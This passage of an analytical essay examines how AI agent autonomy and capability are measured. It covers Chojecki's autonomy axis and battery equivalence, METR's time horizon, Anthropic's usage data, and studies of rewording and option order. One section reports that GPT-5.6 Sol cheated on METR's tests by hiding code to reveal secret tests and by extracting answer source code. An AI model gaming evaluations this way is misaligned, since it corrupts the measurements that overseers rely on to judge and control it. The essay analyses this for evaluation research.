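Â = mean over all tasks of min(a(t)/H, 1)

A scaling step then turns this into an axis from 0 to 1.

If H is 50 and two agents are given the same web form to fill in, an agent that finishes in 10 actions scores 0.2, while one that takes 50 actions and never submits the form scores 1, because the formula doesn't require success. The scaling step can't correct this order, since it never turns a higher raw score into a lower scaled one. Chojecki advises evaluators to publish the distribution of action counts and the share of tasks completed without human intervention, which would let a careful reader notice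 the second agent's failure but wouldn't change its autonomy score.

Counting actions only on tasks that the agent passes would give the wandering agent 0 and leave the efficient one at 0.2, but a clumsy agent that needs 50 actions to submit the same form would get 1. A developer could also accidentally lower the efficient agent's score to 0.02 with a new scaffold that lets it fill in the whole form with one script, because ten actions would become one.

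Both faults arise because the agent's behaviour sets the length of the task. The evaluator could instead fix each task's length in advance, for instance by timing skilled people, and give credit for that length only when the agent succeeds.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* outlines the procedure. The testers give a model tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, record how consistently it finishes each one, and calculate the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

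The calculation resembles item response theory, with human completion time as the difficulty of a task. The analyst fits a logistic curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6, the chance of success is 0.77 on a 15-minute task, 0.50 on an hour's task and 0.23 on a four-hour one. The horizon is not a running time. A model with a horizon of five hours might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail it in two.

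In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat such attempts.

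| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A few changed verdicts on those tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative ones.

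None of the treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody has checked. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects the test's wording. Based on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, METR judged the model not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

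Even when the model doesn't cheat, the horizon is closer to a measure of capability than of autonomy in the everyday sense. It shows how demanding a software task can be before the model fails half the time. No one is present during the test to help, interrupt or refuse permission, so the result doesn't show how much supervision the agent would need or receive at work.

### Levels of autonomy and measures from real use

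Another approach is to define autonomy by what remains for the human to do. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, and an approver intervenes only when a step is risky or blocked. An observer can only watch the agent or stop it. The levels are ordered, but the distances between them have no meaning, so an average level of 3.5 would be hard to interpret.

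An evaluator can also assess autonomy without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that directs the model, for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspecting the code avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on a task, but shows only what the code permits the agent to do.

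Records of real use show what people let agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

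Turn duration shares a weakness with Chojecki's axis, because a slow or lost agent can have long turns. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy and notes that a better model may finish the same work sooner. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are stronger evidence of greater autonomy than duration alone because they include success, but they come from one company using its own product.

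Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with a METR horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the model's working time and the second is the time a person would need. The gap between them therefore does not measure the size of the overhang.

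### Whether autonomy belongs to the agent or to its permissions

Under Claude Code's default settings, the user must approve each action an agent takes. If every approval counts as an interruption, an agent doing a 50-action job never takes more than one uninterrupted action, so with H at 50 it scores 0.02 on Chojecki's axis. With automatic approval it scores 1, though the model and the finished work may be exactly the same.

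Anthropic's data lend some support to treating autonomy as a matter of permissions. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience chose it in over 40 per cent. The longest turns also grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product all played a part. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, goes further and treats autonomy as a property of a whole infrastructure. His index is the average of four components, including the share of decisions that the system executes without a human override. In a power grid, regulation limits how far the system may modify itself, which keeps one component low regardless of what the software could do. The values he gives are only illustrative.

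Under identical permissions, one agent may finish a job while another stops at the third step to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 12 per cent to request missing credentials or access, and 11 per cent to get approval. Only the last two reasons concern permissions directly. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, so its readiness to continue is partly a trained disposition that it would keep if another customer used it. Permissions also don't fully determine an agent's behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that METR's tasks had forbidden.

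Experienced users approved more actions automatically than new users did, but they also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening. A count of uninterrupted actions would not distinguish an approval click from a serious correction.

How far an agent can get alone under stated permissions is a property of the agent, while how far it actually gets in a company is a property of the deployment. An autonomy score is therefore incomplete without the permissions, just as a boiling point is incomplete without the pressure. In practice, the agent and the deployment can be hard to separate. Approval rules written into the scaffold are part of the agent as tested, while access to a customer's database is not.

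### Evidence on construct validity

The tasks in a test may not measure the quantity the evaluator intended. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks address this problem. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts coded each one for what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

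Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Under 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12.3 per cent took all their items from readily available datasets, and the makers of another 27.0 per cent took some of their items that way. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

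These are reviewers' judgements about articles, and the reviewers did not always agree. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark published without evidence of validity may still work well, but the review establishes that users often have little reason to assume that it does.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. If they do, two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and a test of reasoning should agree less with a test of knowledge. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. They calculated the correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They also checked whether assuming one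 ability or two separate ones better predicted a held-out fifth of the results on individual items.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, while capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label. In some cases the format of a test, such as multiple choice, mattered more than its subject. One score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial releases.

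Two tests may agree weakly because they use the same word for different but legitimate ideas, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a closer look at any benchmark that stands out. Strong agreement also has more than one possible explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in an ordinary factor analysis appeared to represent model size. Kearns then built a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. After accounting for complexity, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than models based only on size-related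 trends. Larger language models may really be better at many things, so a link with size does not rule out a general ability, but it does fit the suggestion by Sühr and colleagues that computing power might explain why benchmark scores correlate.

The evidence is mostly about capability, with very little about autonomy. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one exchange, which rules out most of the work an agent does. An evaluator could run the same check for autonomy by testing a varied set of agents under fixed permissions, scoring them by Chojecki's axis, by time horizon and by the number of human interventions they need, and seeing whether the rankings agree.

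## When two batteries count as the same test

Chojecki counts two batteries as the same only if they contain the same tasks and differ at most in the names of their parts, the numbers that stand for scores and the units of their resources. This is much stricter than requiring them to rank agents alike, which two tests can do while having little else in common, for instance if both mostly reflect the size of the models. The standard matters whenever someone republishes a battery in a new form and wants to compare the new scores with the old ones.

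### Four harmless changes

An evaluator may permute the names of tasks within a family without changing the test. For example, the crew-scheduling task and the van-routing task can swap the names t1 and t2 if each keeps its own scoring map and threshold. Swapping a planning task with a tool-use task is not allowed, because it would change what each family contains. The permutation doesn't cover the order in which an agent meets the tasks, because that order can matter if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next.

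The evaluator may also relabel seeds and drifts, as long as the probabilities stay the same. For example, if the website with a renamed field came up in one run in ten under the old numbering, it must do so under the new one.

The third change rescales the scores. The evaluator may apply a continuous, strictly increasing function to the scores on any task, and may use a different function for each task. The function has to map the range from 0 to 1 onto itself, so 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. For example, the evaluator could take square roots, which changes 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.81 to 0.9. The same function applies to the threshold, so no pass becomes a failure.

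Finally, the evaluator may change the units of a resource, such as minutes to seconds or dollars to cents.

For the scores, the formal condition on each task t is

S′(run on the changed battery) = φ_t(S(run on the original battery))

where φ_t is the rescaling for that task. Chojecki requires this to hold for every possible agent, which no experiment could establish. For the four changes above, it follows from the way the evaluator made the new battery. A reworded task, by contrast, fails the condition as soon as one agent gives the same quality of work on two runs of the original and different qualities on the matching runs of the new version.

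### The space of batteries and its coordinates

Each point in a moduli space stands for a class of objects that count as the same. For example, if position and orientation don't matter, three side lengths describe a triangle completely, so the set of all triangles becomes a region of three-dimensional space. The lengths need a fixed order, such as shortest first, or one triangle would appear at several points.

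Chojecki's moduli space is the set of all batteries, with equivalent ones counted as one. The discrete part of a battery's description, which he calls the skeleton, includes the number of families, the number of tasks in each, the choice of anchors and which thresholds coincide. Batteries with the same skeleton differ in three continuous coordinates: the thresholds (after a transformation described later), a copula and a resource ray.

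A copula describes how the scores on different tasks go together, leaving out how high they are. To build one for two tasks, an analyst replaces every score with its percentile among the scores on the same task and records how often each pair of percentiles occurs. If the runs that go well on t1 are always the ones that go well on t2, the pairs lie along the diagonal of a square. If the two tasks are unrelated, the pairs spread evenly over the square. In symbols, the joint distribution of the two scores is

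F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of the separate scores and C is the copula. The copula holds the difference between the earlier agent that passed both tasks or neither and the one that passed each independently.

The resource ray records the proportions in which a run uses its resources. A run that takes 2 minutes and 1,000 tokens lies on the same ray as one that takes 20 minutes and 10,000 tokens.

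This last coordinate does not work as intended. Changing units should not change a battery's coordinate, but if an evaluator converts minutes to seconds, the first run becomes 120 and 1,000, which lies on a different ray. A ray stays the same only when all resources are multiplied by the same factor, but the allowed changes can multiply each resource by a different one. If the coordinate ignored those changes too, any two runs that used some of every resource would look alike, and it would carry almost no information. Rays also hide a tenfold rise in total cost, which a customer would notice. Chojecki acknowledges this, and removes resource rescaling from the allowed changes when a score penalizes absolute cost. A simpler repair is to convert the prices together with the units. Sixty cents a minute becomes one cent a second, and the cost of a run stays the same.

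Equivalent batteries can have different copulas, just as the same triangle can have its sides listed in different orders. Suppose a family has three tasks with equal thresholds, and only t1 and t2 are linked. Permuting the tasks can give an equivalent battery in which only t2 and t3 are linked. Chojecki's coordinates therefore represent some points of the space more than once. Treating permuted copulas as equal is an easy fix.

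### What rescaling does to comparisons

The allowed rescaling of scores causes a more serious problem. In the battery with two planning tasks and two tool-use tasks, agent A had a higher mean score than agent B (0.625 against 0.600) but passed only two tasks, while B passed all four. If we take the square roots of the scores and thresholds on t1 and t2 and leave t3 and t4 unchanged, we get an equivalent battery.

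| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | Mean score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.55 | 0.55 | | |
| Agent A | 0.949 | 0.894 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.661 | 2 |
| Agent B | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.687 | 4 |

Agent B now has the higher mean, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The square root raises middling scores more than high ones, so A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.174 on t1 and from 0.2 to 0.120 on t2. B's leads on the tool-use tasks are unchanged. Each agent still passes the same tasks, because each threshold was rescaled along with its scores.

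In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki describes equivalent batteries as "indistinguishable at the level of agent orderings and capability inferences". But he defines a battery's score as the expected score over its tasks, and the example shows that an ordering by that score can flip. He also requires the changes to preserve "all evaluation statistics". If these statistics include averages, his claim is true, but there is no freedom to rescale. In a battery of two or more tasks, any allowed rescaling that changes the scores can change a ranking by average. If the statistics don't include averages, the scores can still be rescaled, but the claim is false for rankings by average.

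A comparison that holds under every allowed rescaling can depend only on which of two runs scored higher on a task and whether each run passed. It can't depend on the size of the gap between scores. A's 0.9 on t1 counts only as higher than B's 0.6, and a failure at 0.54 differs from one at 0.01 only in ranking higher. Under any allowed rescaling, each agent still leads on two of the four tasks, A on planning and B on tool use, and B still passes twice as many tasks as A.

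Psychologists call this an ordinal scale, a term S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946. On what he called an interval scale, the only permitted changes are adding a constant to every score and multiplying every score by the same positive number. Neither changes the order of averages. For example, if one city has a higher average temperature than another in Celsius, it also does in Fahrenheit.

The right treatment depends on where the scores come from. If one evaluator gives 0.7 for booking the right hotel but the wrong room, another could reasonably give 0.85. No fact about the booking determines which score is correct, so full invariance is a sensible precaution. But if the score is the share of 100 customer records that the agent filled in correctly, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 is 30 records, and full invariance discards that difference even though the customer cares about it. The problem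 does not arise for tests that score every attempt as 0 or 1, such as SWE-bench, because the allowed functions leave both values fixed.

### The probability integral transform

Chojecki tries to remove the arbitrary scale with the probability integral transform, which replaces each score with the share of scores at or below it:

u = F(s)

where s is the score and F its distribution function. If 70 per cent of scores on a task are at most 0.64, a score of 0.64 becomes 0.7. After the evaluator takes square roots, the score is 0.8, but the same 70 per cent lie at or below it, so u is still 0.7. When many runs have the same score, a random draw spreads them over the percentiles they share. The threshold Q* becomes τ = F(Q*), and a run passes if u is at least τ.

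The result depends on whose scores make up F, and Chojecki uses the agent's own. Suppose one agent's scores on t1 spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another's spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The second agent is better, but each agent's percentiles within its own scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the transformed scores are identical. This always happens because the transform is designed to make the distribution uniform.

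The agents now differ only in the transformed threshold, τ. For the first agent, 55 per cent of scores lie below 0.55, so τ is 0.55. For the second, τ is 0.1. When scores vary continuously, τ is one minus the agent's pass rate. τ is supposed to be a coordinate of the battery, yet it differs between two agents that took the same battery. The copula and the ray have the same defect, since the copula describes how one agent's scores vary together and the ray describes the resources that agent used. A point in this space therefore describes a battery together with an agent.

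The formula for τ also contains a slip. If a task has only the scores 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1, then F(1), the share of scores at or below 1, equals 1. This makes τ equal to 1, so the agent almost never passes, whatever it does. Using the share of scores strictly below the threshold corrects this. An agent that passes 80 per cent of its runs then gets a τ of 0.2 and still passes 80 per cent after the transform.

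Another problem is that the formula takes F for a given seed and drift. An agent that makes no random choices of its own has only one score for each combination, so its percentile is just the random draw that breaks ties. The copula would then show no link between two tasks even if the same renamed field made the agent fail both.

The usual remedy in psychometrics is a fixed reference population. The evaluator calculates F once, from the scores of a chosen set of agents, and uses it for every agent tested. Transformed scores are then comparable across agents, and the reference population's thresholds and copula are properties of the battery rather than of the agent under test. But each score then gives the agent's position relative to that population, as an IQ score does.

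The choice of reference population can reverse the ranking of A and B, just as the choice of scale did. If the reference agents' scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 on all four tasks, each percentile equals the original score, and A leads by 0.625 to 0.600. Suppose instead that the reference agents are weaker at planning, and the share of them scoring below any score s on t1 and t2 is √s, so half score below 0.25. The percentiles on those tasks are then the square roots in the table, and B leads by 0.687 to 0.661. An evaluator can at least name the reference agents and publish their results, which makes this choice easier to inspect than a scoring rule that gives 0.7 for the wrong room.

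### Duplicated tasks

None of the four changes adds or removes a task. Adding a second copy of t4 gives the battery a different skeleton, which makes it a new test in Chojecki's sense, although the copy tests nothing new. The copy lowers A's mean from 0.625 to 0.56 while B's stays at 0.600, which puts B ahead. Averaging within each family first reduces this effect but does not remove it, leaving A at about 0.608. Chojecki also defines looser maps between batteries, one of which sends both copies to the original t4. His mathematics can therefore express the redundancy, but it still treats the two batteries as different tests.

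*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) treats redundancy as the central problem. It proposes Nash averaging, a method designed so that redundant copies of a task or an agent don't affect the results and nobody has to decide by hand which ones to keep. The method turns the evaluation data into a game in which one player chooses a mixture of agents to get the highest score and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The equilibrium mixture supplies the weights for the average. When several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads its weights most evenly. A second copy of a hard task gives the second player no new way to lower the score, so the two copies can share the weight that one would have had.

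Suppose three programs called rock, paper and scissors play each other. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each about 99 per cent of the time (log-odds of 4.6). The plain average of each program's log-odds is 0. If someone enters a second copy of rock, paper's average rises to 1.15 and scissors' falls to −1.15, because paper usually beats the extra opponent and scissors usually loses to it. Nash averaging instead splits rock's weight of one third into one sixth for each copy and leaves paper and scissors at one third each, so all the Nash-weighted averages stay at 0.

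Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one agent. The human players tied with the best programs. The researchers conclude that earlier reports of better-than-human performance arose because too many of the games suited the programs. The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents with positive weight in an equilibrium always get equal scores. The researchers also had to put the game scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest results in the data. A different increasing scale could have produced different weights, so a method that is unaffected by copies can still be sensitive to rescaling.

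Real test batteries seldom contain exact copies, and near-copies are harder to handle. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in which a tiny change in the results makes the equilibrium jump and one agent's average drop from 0 to about −1.5. They also warn that the method takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly calls invariance to copied tasks highly constraining, because it leaves no way to give an important task more weight, and the final assessment may rest on only a few tasks. A hotel chain whose agents make a hundred bookings for every refund has good reason to give bookings more weight.

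*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, later extended the idea to games with any number of players. It compares language models in a three-player game. Two players each choose a model, and each earns their own model's score minus the other's. The third chooses a task and earns the size of that difference, so this player gains by choosing tasks that separate the models. A model's rating is the gain a player could expect from switching to it at an especially stable equilibrium. On LiveBench, with 18 tasks and data from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each strong on a different task. Marris and colleagues consider the tie a strength of the method because no model was best at everything, but it gives little help to a buyer who has to pick one.

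Copies of agents distort leaderboards too. In an arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates what happens when a developer enters a clone of its own model. For some models on the expert, multi-turn and coding leaderboards, one clone improved the rank by around eight places on average. These leaderboards averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The models that gained also had close rivals, so a small rise in score moved them past several others. The very best and very worst models gained little.

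Voting theory offers rules that resist such entries. If each task is treated as a voter that ranks the agents, a rule called Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when someone adds clones of an agent. It uses only the order of agents on each task, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result either. But as Marris and colleagues point out, voting methods ignore how large the differences were. Copied tasks can also still change the result. A and B tie at two tasks each, and a second copy of t4 gives B a majority of three to two. The guarantee doesn't prevent estimation errors either. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests methods that choose which task to run next and finds that ranking errors generally rose after the researchers added clones.

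### Equating and invariance in psychometrics

Examination boards regularly write new versions of a test, with questions a little easier or harder than the old ones. The versions don't need to be identical, because the boards estimate a conversion between their scores, which is called equating.

In linear equating, a score on version X corresponds to the score on version Y that is the same number of standard deviations from the mean. If one population averages 60 on X with a standard deviation of 10, and 55 on Y with a standard deviation of 8, then 70 on X corresponds to 63 on Y. Equipercentile equating matches percentiles instead:

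y = F_Y⁻¹(F_X(x))

The inner step is again the probability integral transform, but here F_X and F_Y describe the same population. The result is a score on version Y rather than just a percentile.

Equating assumes that both versions measure the same ability with about the same reliability. It should also give nearly the same score conversion for different groups of test-takers. In 1980, Frederic Lord set a demanding standard, that people at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version over the other. He showed that, in realistic conditions, this standard can be met exactly only if the scores contain no error or the versions are already parallel. Examination boards therefore accept an approximation. AI evaluators could do the same by running a varied set of agents on both batteries, estimating the conversion from half the agents and checking it on the rest. Unlike people,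 agents without stored memories can take both batteries without practice or fatigue affecting their scores.

Converting total scores can hide problems with individual items. Differential item functioning occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. Suppose an item in the logistic model has a discrimination of 1.5 for both groups, but a difficulty of 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. People with an ability of 1 then pass it 68 per cent of the time in the first group and 32 per cent in the second. The same calculation applies to two families of AI models, provided the analyst has a sound way to match them for ability.

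Measurement invariance, the condition that Sühr and colleagues ask for, is about whether one battery measures different groups of agents in the same way. Chojecki's equivalence is about whether changing the battery leaves the results intact for all agents. A battery can therefore give the same results in every notation and still be unfair to one kind of agent. Comparing group averages requires the constants (α_i in the factor model) to be equal across groups, as well as the loadings. If one group's constants are 0.1 lower, its members score 0.1 less on each test than equally able members of the other group.

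Translation raises both problems, because the text changes and often the test-takers do too. Psychologists normally have a second translator check the translation, then compare the loadings and constants across languages. None of Chojecki's four changes translates or rewords a task, so in his space a translated or reworded task is a different test until someone shows otherwise.

### How rewording changes scores

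Equating can remove the effect of a new wording that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but no single conversion can correct for a wording that raises some models' scores and lowers others'. Experiments have found both kinds of effect.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded paraphrases that reused too many of the original words and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. They also turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording. People who judged about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases that the two had the same meaning.

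On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored lower on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Most of this drop was common to all the models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.9. The changes varied less between models on GSM8K, but even differences of that size can affect the order at the top. GPT-4.1-mini led GPT-4.1 by 94.9 to 94.0 per cent on the original questions and trailed it by 89.6 to 89.7 across the wordings. With 989 questions, both gaps are too small to show that either model is better.

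Answers to individual questions were much less stable than the averages. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 52.3 per cent with the original wording and 52.7 per cent when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all the wordings. But the result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed on 16.5 per cent of the questions, or about 84 of 511, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Across all models and tests, the share of results that changed reached 23 per cent. A few of these changes may come from paraphrases that altered the meaning, but the human check suggests that they are a minority.

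Two such versions are nearly interchangeable for a leaderboard based on averages, but not for anyone who needs to know which tasks an agent can do. They are also far from equivalent in Chojecki's sense, which requires them to match run by run.

Rankings were fairly stable in a larger study. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and gave them to 34 models. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases; on MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The rankings from the original and paraphrased questions had a Kendall correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark, so if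 there were no ties, fewer than 5 per cent of pairs of models changed order.

That result depends partly on which models were tested. Their average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, and models so far apart will keep their order under almost any wording. The result is weaker evidence about the few leading models whose scores differ by a point or two. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that memorized questions explain some of the losses, since a paraphrase no longer matches the text a model has seen. Older benchmarks did show somewhat more losses, which fits this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

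### Wording or scoring?

Differences in ranking could come from the scoring map. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) note that labelling the answer options on the science test ARC-Challenge with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-source models. They suspected that automatic scoring was rejecting correct answers that came in an unexpected form. To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks under 12 sets of instructions, keeping the content of the questions the same. They scored the results once with conventional rules and once with a language model as the judge.

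Under the conventional rules, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point and raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open-source models from 0.30 to 0.92. The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

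Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the reported sensitivity comes from evaluation rather than from the models. Their evidence is good for instructions and answer formats, but it does not contradict the results on reworded questions. Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer format fixed, so a change of format cannot explain why the answers changed. Hua and colleagues' own data also show some instability in individual answers. Human annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under 12 sets of instructions. The model was right under all 12 sets or wrong under all 12 on only 73 per cent of the questions.

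### How the order of options changes scores

Unlike permuting tasks, shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question changes what the agent sees. In Chojecki's terms, the seed could set the order of the options. Renumbering the seeds would then produce an equivalent battery, but replacing a random order with a fixed one would change the probabilities and produce a different battery.

The effect can be large for small or older models. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that a base model was right 77.1 per cent of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0 per cent when it came last. Further training reduced the gap to 2.9 points, and when the options were shuffled during training, the model did slightly better with the correct option last. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), where a question can have several correct options, shuffling the options once lowered the scores of all three models tested.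 Claude 3 Haiku's rate of fully correct answers fell by 24 points.

Shuffling the answer choices has had little or no effect on the accuracy of stronger models. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) finds changes of less than one point for two models on medical questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) finds no significant change for five leading models on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 got 76 right in the original order and 75 after shuffling. With so few questions and errors, the test could only have detected a very large effect. The same study tested eight models on ten more practice tests and again found no position bias. It could rule out a difference of two points or more on each section for only three of them, including GPT-5.

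A model's answers can change even when its accuracy stays stable. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling all 20 options in each question changed 17.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0 per cent of Gemma 4 12B's. The researchers also tried moving only the options that each model had not considered plausible when it judged them one at a time. This still changed 15.3 and 6.0 per cent of the answers, respectively, so the order of options that a model had practically ruled out affected its choice among the rest.

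*Prism-1* (2026) tests the same two models after training on shuffled options. Listing the options from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2 per cent of one model's answers and 8.5 per cent of the other's, but did not change accuracy. Adding one irrelevant option made the models switch between the original options in about 3 per cent of cases. An evaluator who fixes the order gets repeatable results, but only for that order.

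Nearly all of these experiments use single questions, and rewording may have a different effect on a task that takes an agent fifty steps. An early misreading could ruin everything after it, or the agent could notice the mistake and recover. Evaluators can test this by including several wordings of each task in the battery as Chojecki's drifts, with stated probabilities. Every score then averages over the wordings, and the record of runs shows how much each agent's performance depends on them.

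## Axioms for a reasonable score

A score functional is a rule for turning an agent's results on a fixed test battery into one real number. Its input is the agent representation, which is the joint distribution of task scores and resource use. Many such rules are useless because, for example, they give every agent the same score. Chojecki therefore sets out four axioms that any reasonable score of autonomy or general intelligence should satisfy, and calls a rule that satisfies them an AAI functional.

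### The four axioms

Naturality requires the score to stay the same when the evaluator replaces the battery with an equivalent one. For example, renumbering the tasks or reporting an agent's running time in seconds instead of minutes should not change its score.

Restricted monotonicity requires that an agent's score not fall when its new results dominate its old ones and neither the variance between its family means nor its expected cost rises. New results dominate old ones in the increasing concave order if the expected value of ψ(q) is at least as high as before for every function ψ that increases with a run's score q and never gets steeper. For example, an agent that scores 0.6 on every run dominates one that scores 0.9 on half its runs and 0.3 on the rest, because it has the same average with less risk. The axiom is restricted because it doesn't apply to improvements that make an agent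 more uneven across families or more expensive.

Threshold calibration requires the score to rise when an agent becomes more likely to reach a task's threshold, and to be most sensitive near the threshold. This is because, if the threshold marks where work becomes usable, a small improvement that crosses it is worth more to a customer than an equal improvement far below it.

Generality requires the score to treat the family means symmetrically and penalize dispersion between them. Otherwise, an agent could score highly by excelling at one kind of work despite doing poorly at everything else.

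Chojecki uses q for both the score and the pass, so it is unclear whether the axioms rank agents A and B from the four-task battery. If restricted monotonicity applies to scores, it does not rank them, because A is better at planning and B at tool use. If it applies to passes, B must score at least as high as A, because B passes all four tasks, A passes only two, and their costs are equal. The axiom refers to "success indicators", which suggests passes, but Chojecki treats q as a score in the proof that follows.

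### The tractable instance

Chojecki offers one formula as a "tractable instance" of the axioms:

Φ = Σ_k w_k E[mean of ψ_t(q(t), Q*(t)) over tasks t in F_k] − λ Var_k(E[q̄(F_k)]) − γ E[Cost(r)]

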